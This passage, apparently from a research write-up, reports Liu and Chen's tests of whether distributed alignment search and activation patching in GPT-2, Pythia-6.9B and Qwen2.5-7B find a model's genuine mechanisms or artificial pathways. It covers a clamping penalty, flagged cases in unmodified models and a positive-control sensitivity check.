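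On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. So a direction that worked through the model's own computation existed, but without the penalty DAS selected one that scored slightly higher.

With hijack pathways, the penalty reduced restricted DAS's success rate from 66% to 17%, but all the remaining successes were pathway-dominated. If the genuine signal isn't available to DAS, the penalty can make false successes rarer without making the remaining ones more trustworthy. Liu and Chen tested the penalty at only one site in GPT-2, so it may not work as well in larger models.

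### What happens in unmodified models

To look for naturally occurring cases, Liu and Chen measured HPC in models without planted pathways. They also added the task of choosing the name that appears only once. They flagged a success if its HPC exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, an average of at most 0.8% of successes were flagged for any model and task.

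Restricted DAS gave a less uniform result. The table shows what happened when they excluded the ordinary DAS direction and only the single direction of greatest variation:

| Model | Task | Success rate | Flagged successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 30.4% | 0 of 780 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 32.7% | 0 of 841 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Choosing a name | 23.8% | 0 of 611 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 2.8% | 10 of 71 |
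| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 6.0% | 49 of 154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Choosing a name | 8.0% | 0 of 206 |

Restricted DAS often succeeded in Pythia-6.9B without any flagged cases, probably because the model spreads the genuine signal over several directions and excluding one or two leaves enough for DAS to find.

In Qwen, about a third of the successes on agreement were flagged. All the flagged cases in Qwen came from the last token at layer 20, where whole-state patching produced none. They involved neurons that are often active on natural inputs, but the patch had pushed these neurons outside their usual range. The patched states were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural states, by local-PCA distance, as those from whole-state patching at the same site.

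Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because no planted pathway is available to confirm them. Clamping can make a patch seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is if later layers respond to the clamping itself. Still, an evaluator should inspect these cases before treating the restricted subspace as part of the model's mechanism.

The absence of flags elsewhere is strong evidence only if the check is sensitive. Liu and Chen measured its sensitivity with a positive control, applying the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The check flagged 80% to 94% of those that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. For the gender task in Pythia-6.9B, it flagged 0.3% of the in-range cases. At that rate, it would flag only about two of the 780 successes in the first row of the table, even if all of them used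 in-range pathways.
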